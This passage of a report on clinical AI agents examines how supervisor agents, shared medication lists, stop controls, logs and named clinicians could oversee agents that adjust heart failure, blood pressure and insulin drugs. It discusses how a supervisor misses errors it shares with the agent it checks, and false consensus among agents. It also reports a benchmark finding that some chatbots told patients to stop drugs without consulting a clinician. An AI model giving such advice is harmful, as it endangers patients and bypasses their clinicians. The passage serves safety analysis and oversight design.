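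In the ibuprofen case, the patient's record doesn't list the drug. If she never mentions it, both agents may well attribute her rise in potassium to the enalapril increase just before it. If she does mention it but the first agent leaves it out of its notes, the supervisor could catch the omission only if it reads the whole conversation and not just the notes.

ARPA-H's target for the heart failure agent is a serious error rate below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second, though its table of targets doesn't define a serious error. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 medication decisions, 30 of which contain a serious error, and the supervisor catches 95% of those errors but wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions. One or two serious errors would reach patients, and clinicians would have to review nearly 50 sound decisions. Many more errors could reach patients if the supervisor tends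 to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Now suppose that ten of the 30 errors come from faults that both agents share, and that the supervisor misses all ten. It would also miss one of the other 20, so 11 serious errors would reach patients. An evaluator who planted only errors that contradict the record could miss this weakness. The evaluator should also test cases where the record is wrong or incomplete, and report how often both agents fail on the same case.

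Stopping the agent can also be unsafe. If the supervisor switches it to safe mode the day after an enalapril increase, the patient still needs her blood test, and someone has to read the result. A clinic that relied on the agent for hundreds of patients would need enough staff to take over that work immediately.

### The planned tests

ADVOCATE has no patient outcomes yet. In November 2026, Atman Health (2026) was still preparing for FDA review, and in early December, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page listed aims and teams but no results.

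The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the agents in two rounds of tests, which will include unusual cases meant to find the agents' limits. ARPA-H will use the results to help decide which teams continue. The agents must perform about as well as cardiologists, or better, in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy.

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that employs its own doctors, will receive up to $16 million over three years. Its researchers will start with existing patient records. Kaiser says they will then bring into clinics the agents that suggest treatments accurately, with cardiologists overseeing them. ARPA-H expects some of Kaiser's deployments to run in shadow mode.

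Shadow mode is a safe way to find obvious mistakes, but agreement with doctors is a poor measure of success when so many patients are undertreated. If the agent proposes more enalapril and the doctor leaves the dose unchanged, the agent may be right. The patient's next potassium result won't show who was right, because she never took the higher dose. Specialists would have to judge such disagreements without knowing which proposal came from the agent.

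After a pilot, Kaiser plans a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres. Half of the patients and their doctors will have the agent's help with treatment decisions, and the rest will have routine care with standard decision tools. This is a good, demanding comparison. But Kaiser describes an agent that assists doctors, whereas ARPA-H wants one that can act alone. A good result would be evidence for an agent that proposes doses, but much weaker evidence for one that changes prescriptions without approval.

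The trial may also fail to detect an effect on admissions. ARPA-H allows 15 months for this phase, including setup and enrolment. If 10% of the usual-care group were admitted for heart failure during the trial, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It is more likely to show whether more patients reach their target doses.

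The Duke Clinical Research Institute leads the other test group, which includes rural clinics and a consortium of five health systems with large rural populations. It plans to test both the agents and their supervisors. Testing in rural areas matters because ARPA-H justifies the programme largely by the shortage of cardiologists, and nearly half of US counties have none. An agent that works well at Kaiser, where a cardiologist can take over a difficult case, could be much less safe in a county where the nearest one is hours away.

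ARPA-H barred the health systems that test the agents from also building them, but some looser ties remain. UpDoc's founders ran their first trial at Stanford, which is now building the supervisor, and Atman's new advisory board includes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who founded the Duke institute. Both ties are good reasons for the Johns Hopkins laboratory to publish its results in full, including those for the agents that ARPA-H drops, though neither is evidence of bias.

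## One patient, several agents: who may change what

ADVOCATE's heart failure agent will have a supervisor to check it, but many people with heart failure also have diabetes, kidney disease or high blood pressure. Companies are mostly building agents for one condition at a time, so some patients could end up with agents from several companies, and those agents may never have been tested together.

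A clinical guideline for one disease can miss interactions with drugs recommended for another. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) examined what could happen if doctors followed 12 British guidelines together. It found 133 potentially serious interactions involving the drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes, and 111 involving those for heart failure. The heart failure guideline explicitly discussed none of its 111. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so a count today would differ. But an agent built on a single guideline would still have that guideline's gaps.

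### A constructed case

This patient and her readings are invented. She is 74 and has type 2 diabetes, a weakly pumping heart, moderate kidney disease and high blood pressure. She takes long-acting insulin, enalapril, bisoprolol, furosemide and spironolactone. Three agents monitor her, each under a plan from a different specialist, and she also asks a general chatbot about her health.

| Agent | What it reads | What it may change |
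|---|---|---|
| Glucose agent | Glucose sensor, symptoms, insulin doses she logs | Insulin |
| Heart failure agent | Scale, blood pressure cuff, blood tests, symptoms | Enalapril, bisoprolol, furosemide |
| Blood pressure agent | The same cuff, blood tests | Enalapril, amlodipine |
| Chatbot | Whatever she types or pastes | Nothing, but it gives advice |

No agent is responsible for her kidneys, although kidney disease affects how most of these drugs should be used. Dumbreck and colleagues also counted the cases in which another common condition made a recommended drug unsuitable or changed the dose needed. Kidney disease accounted for 27 of the 32 cases for diabetes drugs and all ten for heart failure drugs. This patient is not unusual, since about 23% of people with heart failure had kidney disease.

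### Two agents lower her blood pressure

On Monday the patient's systolic pressure is 138 mmHg, and two agents each make a change that would be reasonable on its own. The heart failure agent doubles her enalapril because she is below the target dose and her pressure is high enough to allow an increase. The same morning, the blood pressure agent starts amlodipine because her average is above 130 mmHg.

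Two weeks later her pressure is 118 when she sits, which satisfies both plans. But it drops to 93 when she stands up, and she feels faint. Neither agent requested a standing reading. Each agent's records also show a fall of 20 after its own change, so each could overestimate its drug's effect on her.

The two agents also have different goals. The blood pressure agent aims to lower the patient's blood pressure. The heart failure agent raises enalapril because higher doses help the heart, and a fall in blood pressure is a side effect that limits the dose. By lowering her blood pressure with amlodipine, the blood pressure agent reduces how much enalapril she can tolerate, even though enalapril would help her heart more.

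Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about her dizziness, and it tells her to skip her enalapril until she feels better. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, found that some made this kind of mistake, telling patients to pause or stop a drug, such as metformin, without advising them to check with a clinician. The agents' pass rates for clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%.

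Skipping enalapril might be sensible for a day, but the chatbot doesn't tell anyone that the patient has stopped taking it. Her blood pressure rises again while her record still shows the full dose, so the blood pressure agent doubles her amlodipine. When she feels better and restarts enalapril, she gets the effect of the full enalapril dose and the doubled amlodipine together.

### Swollen ankles

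Amlodipine widens small blood vessels, and fluid can leak from them into the ankles. When the patient reports swelling, the heart failure agent attributes it to worsening heart failure and doubles her furosemide. The blood pressure agent's choice of amlodipine was consistent with the British heart failure guideline that Dumbreck and colleagues reviewed, which suggested considering the drug for patients who also have high blood pressure.

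Doctors make the same error when they treat one drug's side effect with another drug, which is called a prescribing cascade. Vouri, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced*, looked for it in American insurance records. Among 55,818 people who started an amlodipine-type drug and a furosemide-type diuretic within a year of each other, 36,608 started the diuretic second and 19,210 started it first. After adjustment for prescribing trends, the ratio of diuretic-second to diuretic-first was 1.87. It should have been close to 1 if taking the amlodipine-type drug had no influence on starting the diuretic.

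Part of the excess is probably due to worsening blood pressure, because the ratio was also raised, at 1.27, for enalapril and related drugs, which don't usually cause swollen ankles. Vouri and colleagues estimate that 1.4% of people starting an amlodipine-type drug went through the cascade within a year. Allowing for the rise seen with the enalapril group would lower that to about 1%.

The study excluded patients with heart failure because the diuretic might have been treating their disease. An agent faces the same uncertainty with this patient. It could check when she started amlodipine and whether her weight has changed, since weight may hardly change when amlodipine causes the swelling. The usual remedy for that swelling is to lower or stop the amlodipine. *Amlodipine and frusemide* notes that a diuretic may not relieve it and can cause dehydration, low blood pressure and disturbed salt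 levels. In this case, the patient's ankles stay swollen, she loses fluid she needed, and her kidney function gets worse.

### Low glucose without the usual signs

The kidneys help clear insulin from the body, so each dose lasts longer as her kidney function falls. The glucose agent has no access to her blood tests and keeps raising her insulin dose under its rule. That week the heart failure agent also increases her bisoprolol.

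Like other beta blockers, bisoprolol can hide the racing heart and trembling that warn of low glucose, though it usually doesn't hide sweating. When the glucose agent asks the patient whether she has felt shaky or had a pounding heart, she truthfully answers no.

Her glucose sensor doesn't depend on symptoms, so it should still detect low glucose. The danger is greatest when the sensor is disconnected or wrong, or its alarm fails to sound. The beta blocker protects her heart, so withholding it would be a poor solution. It would be safer for the heart failure agent to report each increase in its dose, so that the glucose agent also asks about sweating and confusion. If her kidney function falls, insulin increases should also pause until a clinician has looked at the dose.

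### A faulty cuff

Suppose her blood pressure cuff reads 20 mmHg too high. Her true pressure is 96, but all the software receives a reading of 116. That is above the heart failure agent's lower safety limit of 100, so the agent raises her enalapril dose. If her true pressure were 115, the cuff would show 135 and the blood pressure agent would increase her amlodipine. A clinician who saw both agents increasing treatment might take their agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same faulty cuff. A glucose sensor that reads falsely low, like those in the Abbott recall, could mislead both the glucose agent and a chatbot in the same way.

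*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines false agreement between language models that play different specialists and discuss a case. In about 17% of 14,400 test runs, at least one model stated something the case didn't support, and such errors often carried over into later reasoning. In 98% of runs, models repeated their first views instead of going back to the evidence. In 5%, the group overruled a minority that was right.

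These rates are approximate because an automated auditor counted the failures, and experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures in a sample. The models also worked within one system, whereas this patient's agents may never communicate directly. They could still pass on errors through her medical record. If one agent writes "blood pressure uncontrolled" in her notes, another may use the phrase as evidence.

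The best protection against a faulty cuff is a reading from a different device. A clinic could require one before any agent makes a second increase in a drug that lowers blood pressure.

### A result that nobody follows up

A patient's blood test shows a potassium level of 5.9 mmol/L, which needs prompt attention. Her heart failure agent messages her cardiologist and her family doctor. Her blood pressure agent finds a note that the clinic has been informed and sends nothing. Each doctor expects the other to phone her.

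There is some evidence that alerting more people can make follow-up worse. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) examined electronic alerts about critical scans. When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that nobody followed it up in time were about twice as high (confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). The odds were much lower when the radiologist also spoke to someone. The study was observational, so alerts with two recipients may have concerned more complicated patients, but it is plausible that each clinician left the follow-up to the other.

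Three agents also produce more false alerts. If each makes one independent judgement a day with 95% specificity, as in the imaginary clinic, a stable patient has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of at least one false alert a day. Over 30 days the chance is 99%, with four or five false alerts on average. If all the errors came from a shared device and always coincided, only 5% of stable patients would have a false alert on a given day, but each of them would have three at once, which a nurse could easily mistake for strong evidence.

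### How little direct evidence there is

These hazards are mostly inferred from how drugs, devices and clinical teams behave. There appears to be no published trial of patients monitored by several independent agents, and no documented injury from a conflict between two agents. The lack of documented injuries is only weak reassurance, because a hospital would probably record this patient's collapse as a fall, and an investigator would need several companies' logs to find the cause.

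*Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) calls the risks "not yet well-studied" and explains them using an imagined emergency department, where one agent misreads an X-ray and two others use its answer to assign rooms and staff. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds that most evidence on clinical agents comes from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual papers. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists 29 agents used in medicine or related work. By the paper's grading, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation and none had reached a prospective study of its effect on care.

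Researchers also disagree about whether a team of agents works better than one. Xu and colleagues write that multi-agent systems consistently outperform single models. Zhu and colleagues compared six such systems with the same models working alone and found mixed results. Many teams did worse than the single model when that model was already strong. Zhu's comparison is the better guide because it separates the effect of using several agents from the quality of the model.

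Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to this patient's situation, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*. They gave language models four written cases of patients with several conditions, including a man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation. One version worked alone as a family doctor, and another could call in specialist agents to resolve conflicts between treatments. The single agent did as well as the team. The best models gave correct but incomplete advice, while some added unnecessary drugs that caused new conflicts.

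Four cases are too few to settle the question, and newer models might do better. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that adding specialist agents will be enough to resolve conflicts between drugs.

Researchers could safely test several agents on one simulated patient. Li and colleagues built a simulator for glucose control that lets researchers give a virtual patient a prescription that doesn't match her needs, then add illness or exercise. A test of several agents would also need a model of blood pressure, fluid and kidney function. Researchers could run each agent alone, then all of them together, and count the dangerous readings that occur only in the combined run.

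### Who may change a drug, and when

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation that controls all its agents can set rules for the whole system. No company has that control over its competitors' agents. A clinic can refuse to connect an agent to its records unless the company accepts the clinic's rules, but it has no such leverage over a chatbot that the patient uses on her own phone.

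All the agents should read one shared medication list and record their changes there. The heart failure agent would then have seen that the patient had recently started amlodipine. The technology for this exists. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes both FHIR, a standard that lets agents read and write medical records, and newer protocols for passing work between agents.

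But a shared list can still be wrong. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose medication advice is unsafe because its medication list or recent vital signs are out of date. The list in this case would still have shown enalapril at full dose after the chatbot told her to skip it. Someone has to ask her regularly what she is actually taking, and a pharmacist could easily need 20 minutes for that.

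The list would not have stopped the two changes on Monday morning either. Both agents could check it at 8:00, find no recent change, and record an increase at 8:01. To prevent this, the software should make an agent reserve a change before making it, and block any conflicting change until the reserved change is complete or cancelled.

If each drug were assigned to one agent, only the heart failure agent could change enalapril. That would prevent two agents from both doubling its dose, but the blood pressure agent could still start amlodipine on the day the heart failure agent raised enalapril. The clinic should put all drugs that lower blood pressure under the same agent. A clinician should keep control of any drug that could seriously harm the patient because of another of her conditions.

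| Drug | Who may change it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose agent, within a clinician's plan | No increase after a fall in kidney function until a clinician reviews the dose |
| Enalapril, bisoprolol, furosemide, amlodipine | Heart failure agent proposes, clinician approves | One increase at a time |
| Spironolactone | Clinician only | Recent potassium and kidney tests |

The blood pressure agent could then only send alerts, and the clinic might reasonably ask whether it needs that agent at all. Using fewer agents is probably the simplest safety measure. But the heart failure agent must then also be competent at treating blood pressure, and the clinic loses whatever the specialised product did better.

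Waiting two weeks after an increase in enalapril would allow time for a blood test and show the effect of that increase before another change obscures it. But waiting also delays treatment. At one change every two weeks, nine increases in heart failure drugs already take 18 weeks, and adding two steps of amlodipine to the same sequence would make it 22.

The wait should apply only to drugs with overlapping effects. Enalapril is no reason to delay a small insulin change for two weeks. Dose reductions for safety should never wait. A two-week gap also won't catch every side effect. Vouri and colleagues found that most of the extra diuretic prescriptions came in the first four months after patients started the amlodipine-type drug.

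### Alerts and accountability

A single alert queue would show a nurse that the swelling, the fall in kidney function and the dizziness belong to the same patient and began after the same drug changes. Clinicians already struggle with the alerts they get. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* drew on focus groups with 44 staff at two American veterans' facilities. Clinicians reported many alerts that had nothing to do with abnormal results, and considered a lot of them unnecessary.

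However, a shared queue does little about independent false alerts. Among 1,000 stable patients, three agents with 95% specificity would raise about 150 false alerts a day. These would come from about 143 patients, so grouping them by patient would shorten the queue by only seven items. Grouping helps far more when several agents respond to the same event or the same faulty blood pressure cuff. The software must also give each group the urgency of its most urgent alert, or a dangerous potassium result could be hidden under a heading about mild dizziness.

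**One named clinician** should be responsible for this patient's whole treatment, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. Every urgent alert should go to that clinician first, and the system should pass it to the deputy if nobody accepts it in time. This addresses the potassium problem. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, warns that responsibility becomes hard to trace when an outcome results from several agents interacting.

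The clinician also needs the authority to switch off any of the agents and enough paid time to do the job. Without these, naming a clinician mainly decides who will be blamed. The patient's family doctor may be the best choice because the job is to balance her conditions, although difficult changes to her heart drugs would still need a cardiologist.

A supervisory agent could compare all the proposed changes before any reached the patient. When ARPA-H opened ADVOCATE, it described a supervisor that would cover all the clinical AI agents in use, which would suit this patient better than one that checked only the heart failure agent. Such a supervisor would need access to every company's data and would have to assess the combined effect of changes that look safe individually.

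More layers of checking may not help much. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) proposes tiers of agents with different expertise and tests them on safety benchmarks. But Zhu and colleagues found that deferring to a supposedly senior role instead of checking the evidence rose from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third. Some of that rise may have come from harder cases needing more attempts. A clinic should start with a fixed rule that blocks a second increase in blood pressure medication within a week, because it would be cheaper and easier to test.

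### Stop controls and logs

A patient should be able to stop an agent from changing her treatment, but a stop button that turned everything off could be dangerous. Stopping the glucose agent must not stop her insulin. The agent should leave the current dose in place, keep sending urgent alerts and notify the named clinician, who decides whether that dose is still safe. The other agents also need this information, because their plans may depend on someone still adjusting her insulin.

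This would have given her a better option than asking the chatbot when she felt faint. It takes staff time, because staff must call promptly after each stop. Some patients will also stop a useful agent because they are tired of its messages, and the clinic should treat that as a reason to fix the alerts.

Along with its decision, each agent should log the readings it used, the version of the medication list it had and who received any message. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a correct-looking result can hide an unsafe series of steps, and that an early mistake about a patient's identity can affect everything that follows.

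The clinic should also record when a clinician or patient overrides an agent's proposed action, and why. If clinicians repeatedly reject furosemide increases in people who have just started amlodipine, the rule needs changing. But overrides reveal only the problems somebody noticed. To find missed events, staff have to start with falls, admissions and severe lows, including those treated at other hospitals, and look back at what each agent did in the weeks before. Logs can't prevent the first injury, and they are of little use if nobody has time to read them.

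### How many patients one clinician can oversee

Clinicians can supervise an agent closely when it sees few patients. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which clinicians monitored the chatbot AMIE as it questioned patients before a visit, and could step in. None of the 98 conversations needed a safety stop, although clinicians clarified something in five. With so few patients, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be around 3%. This supervision suits a first trial, but a clinic could not keep it up for hundreds of patients with agents running day and night.

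A rough calculation gives a more realistic caseload for patients like this one. Suppose a clinician has 30 hours a week for these patients, and three agents each make one judgement per patient per day. A false alert takes the clinician five minutes. Each patient has one true problem every eight weeks, which takes 20 minutes. Every four weeks, the clinician also spends 15 minutes reviewing the patient's whole treatment. If the agents may propose or make dose changes, each patient has one a week, which takes three minutes to check.

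| What the agents may do | What the clinician does | Patients at 95% specificity | Patients at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send alerts only | Answers alerts and reviews each patient's treatment | About 155 | About 245 |
| Propose doses | Also approves every change | About 125 | About 175 |
| Change doses within a plan | Also checks one change in ten and revises plans when needed | About 150 | About 230 |

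The last row assumes that plans need revising as often as they did in the Stanford insulin trial, and that each revision takes ten minutes. All these numbers are illustrative, but giving agents more authority seems to save less time than one might expect. At 95% specificity, false alerts take more than five minutes of the clinician's time per patient per week, while approving every dose takes three. Better specificity would therefore save more time than ending dose approval, without removing a safeguard.

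Agents that advise patients without a clinician's plan, or deliver the drug themselves, may create little routine work, so the limit on a clinician's caseload should depend instead on what happens when the agents fail. If an outage affected 150 patients and each needed a ten-minute call, the calls would take 25 hours. One clinician could not make them all before some patients needed their next insulin dose, so the clinic would need a backup team or safe written instructions for every patient. For this patient, no agent should advise on or deliver the drugs that lower her blood pressure without a clinician's plan until a trial has tested that agent in people with similar kidney disease.

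Clinics also need some spare capacity, because alert volumes can rise suddenly. Xu and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts increased by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The same rise in false alerts would add nearly six hours of work a week for a clinician overseeing 150 patients. *Beyond Component Testing* cites a survey of 49 healthcare agents, almost none of which could detect drift in their own performance, so the clinic would have to watch for drift itself.

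The German heart failure centre had only about 18 patients for each full-time daytime worker, while the payments in Medicare's ACCESS model could imply 570 per nurse. Software should allow a larger caseload than the German centre's, but no evidence yet supports 570 for patients this ill. A clinic would do better to start with about 50 such patients per clinician, measure how long alerts and reviews take, and add patients only while clinicians still answer urgent alerts on time.
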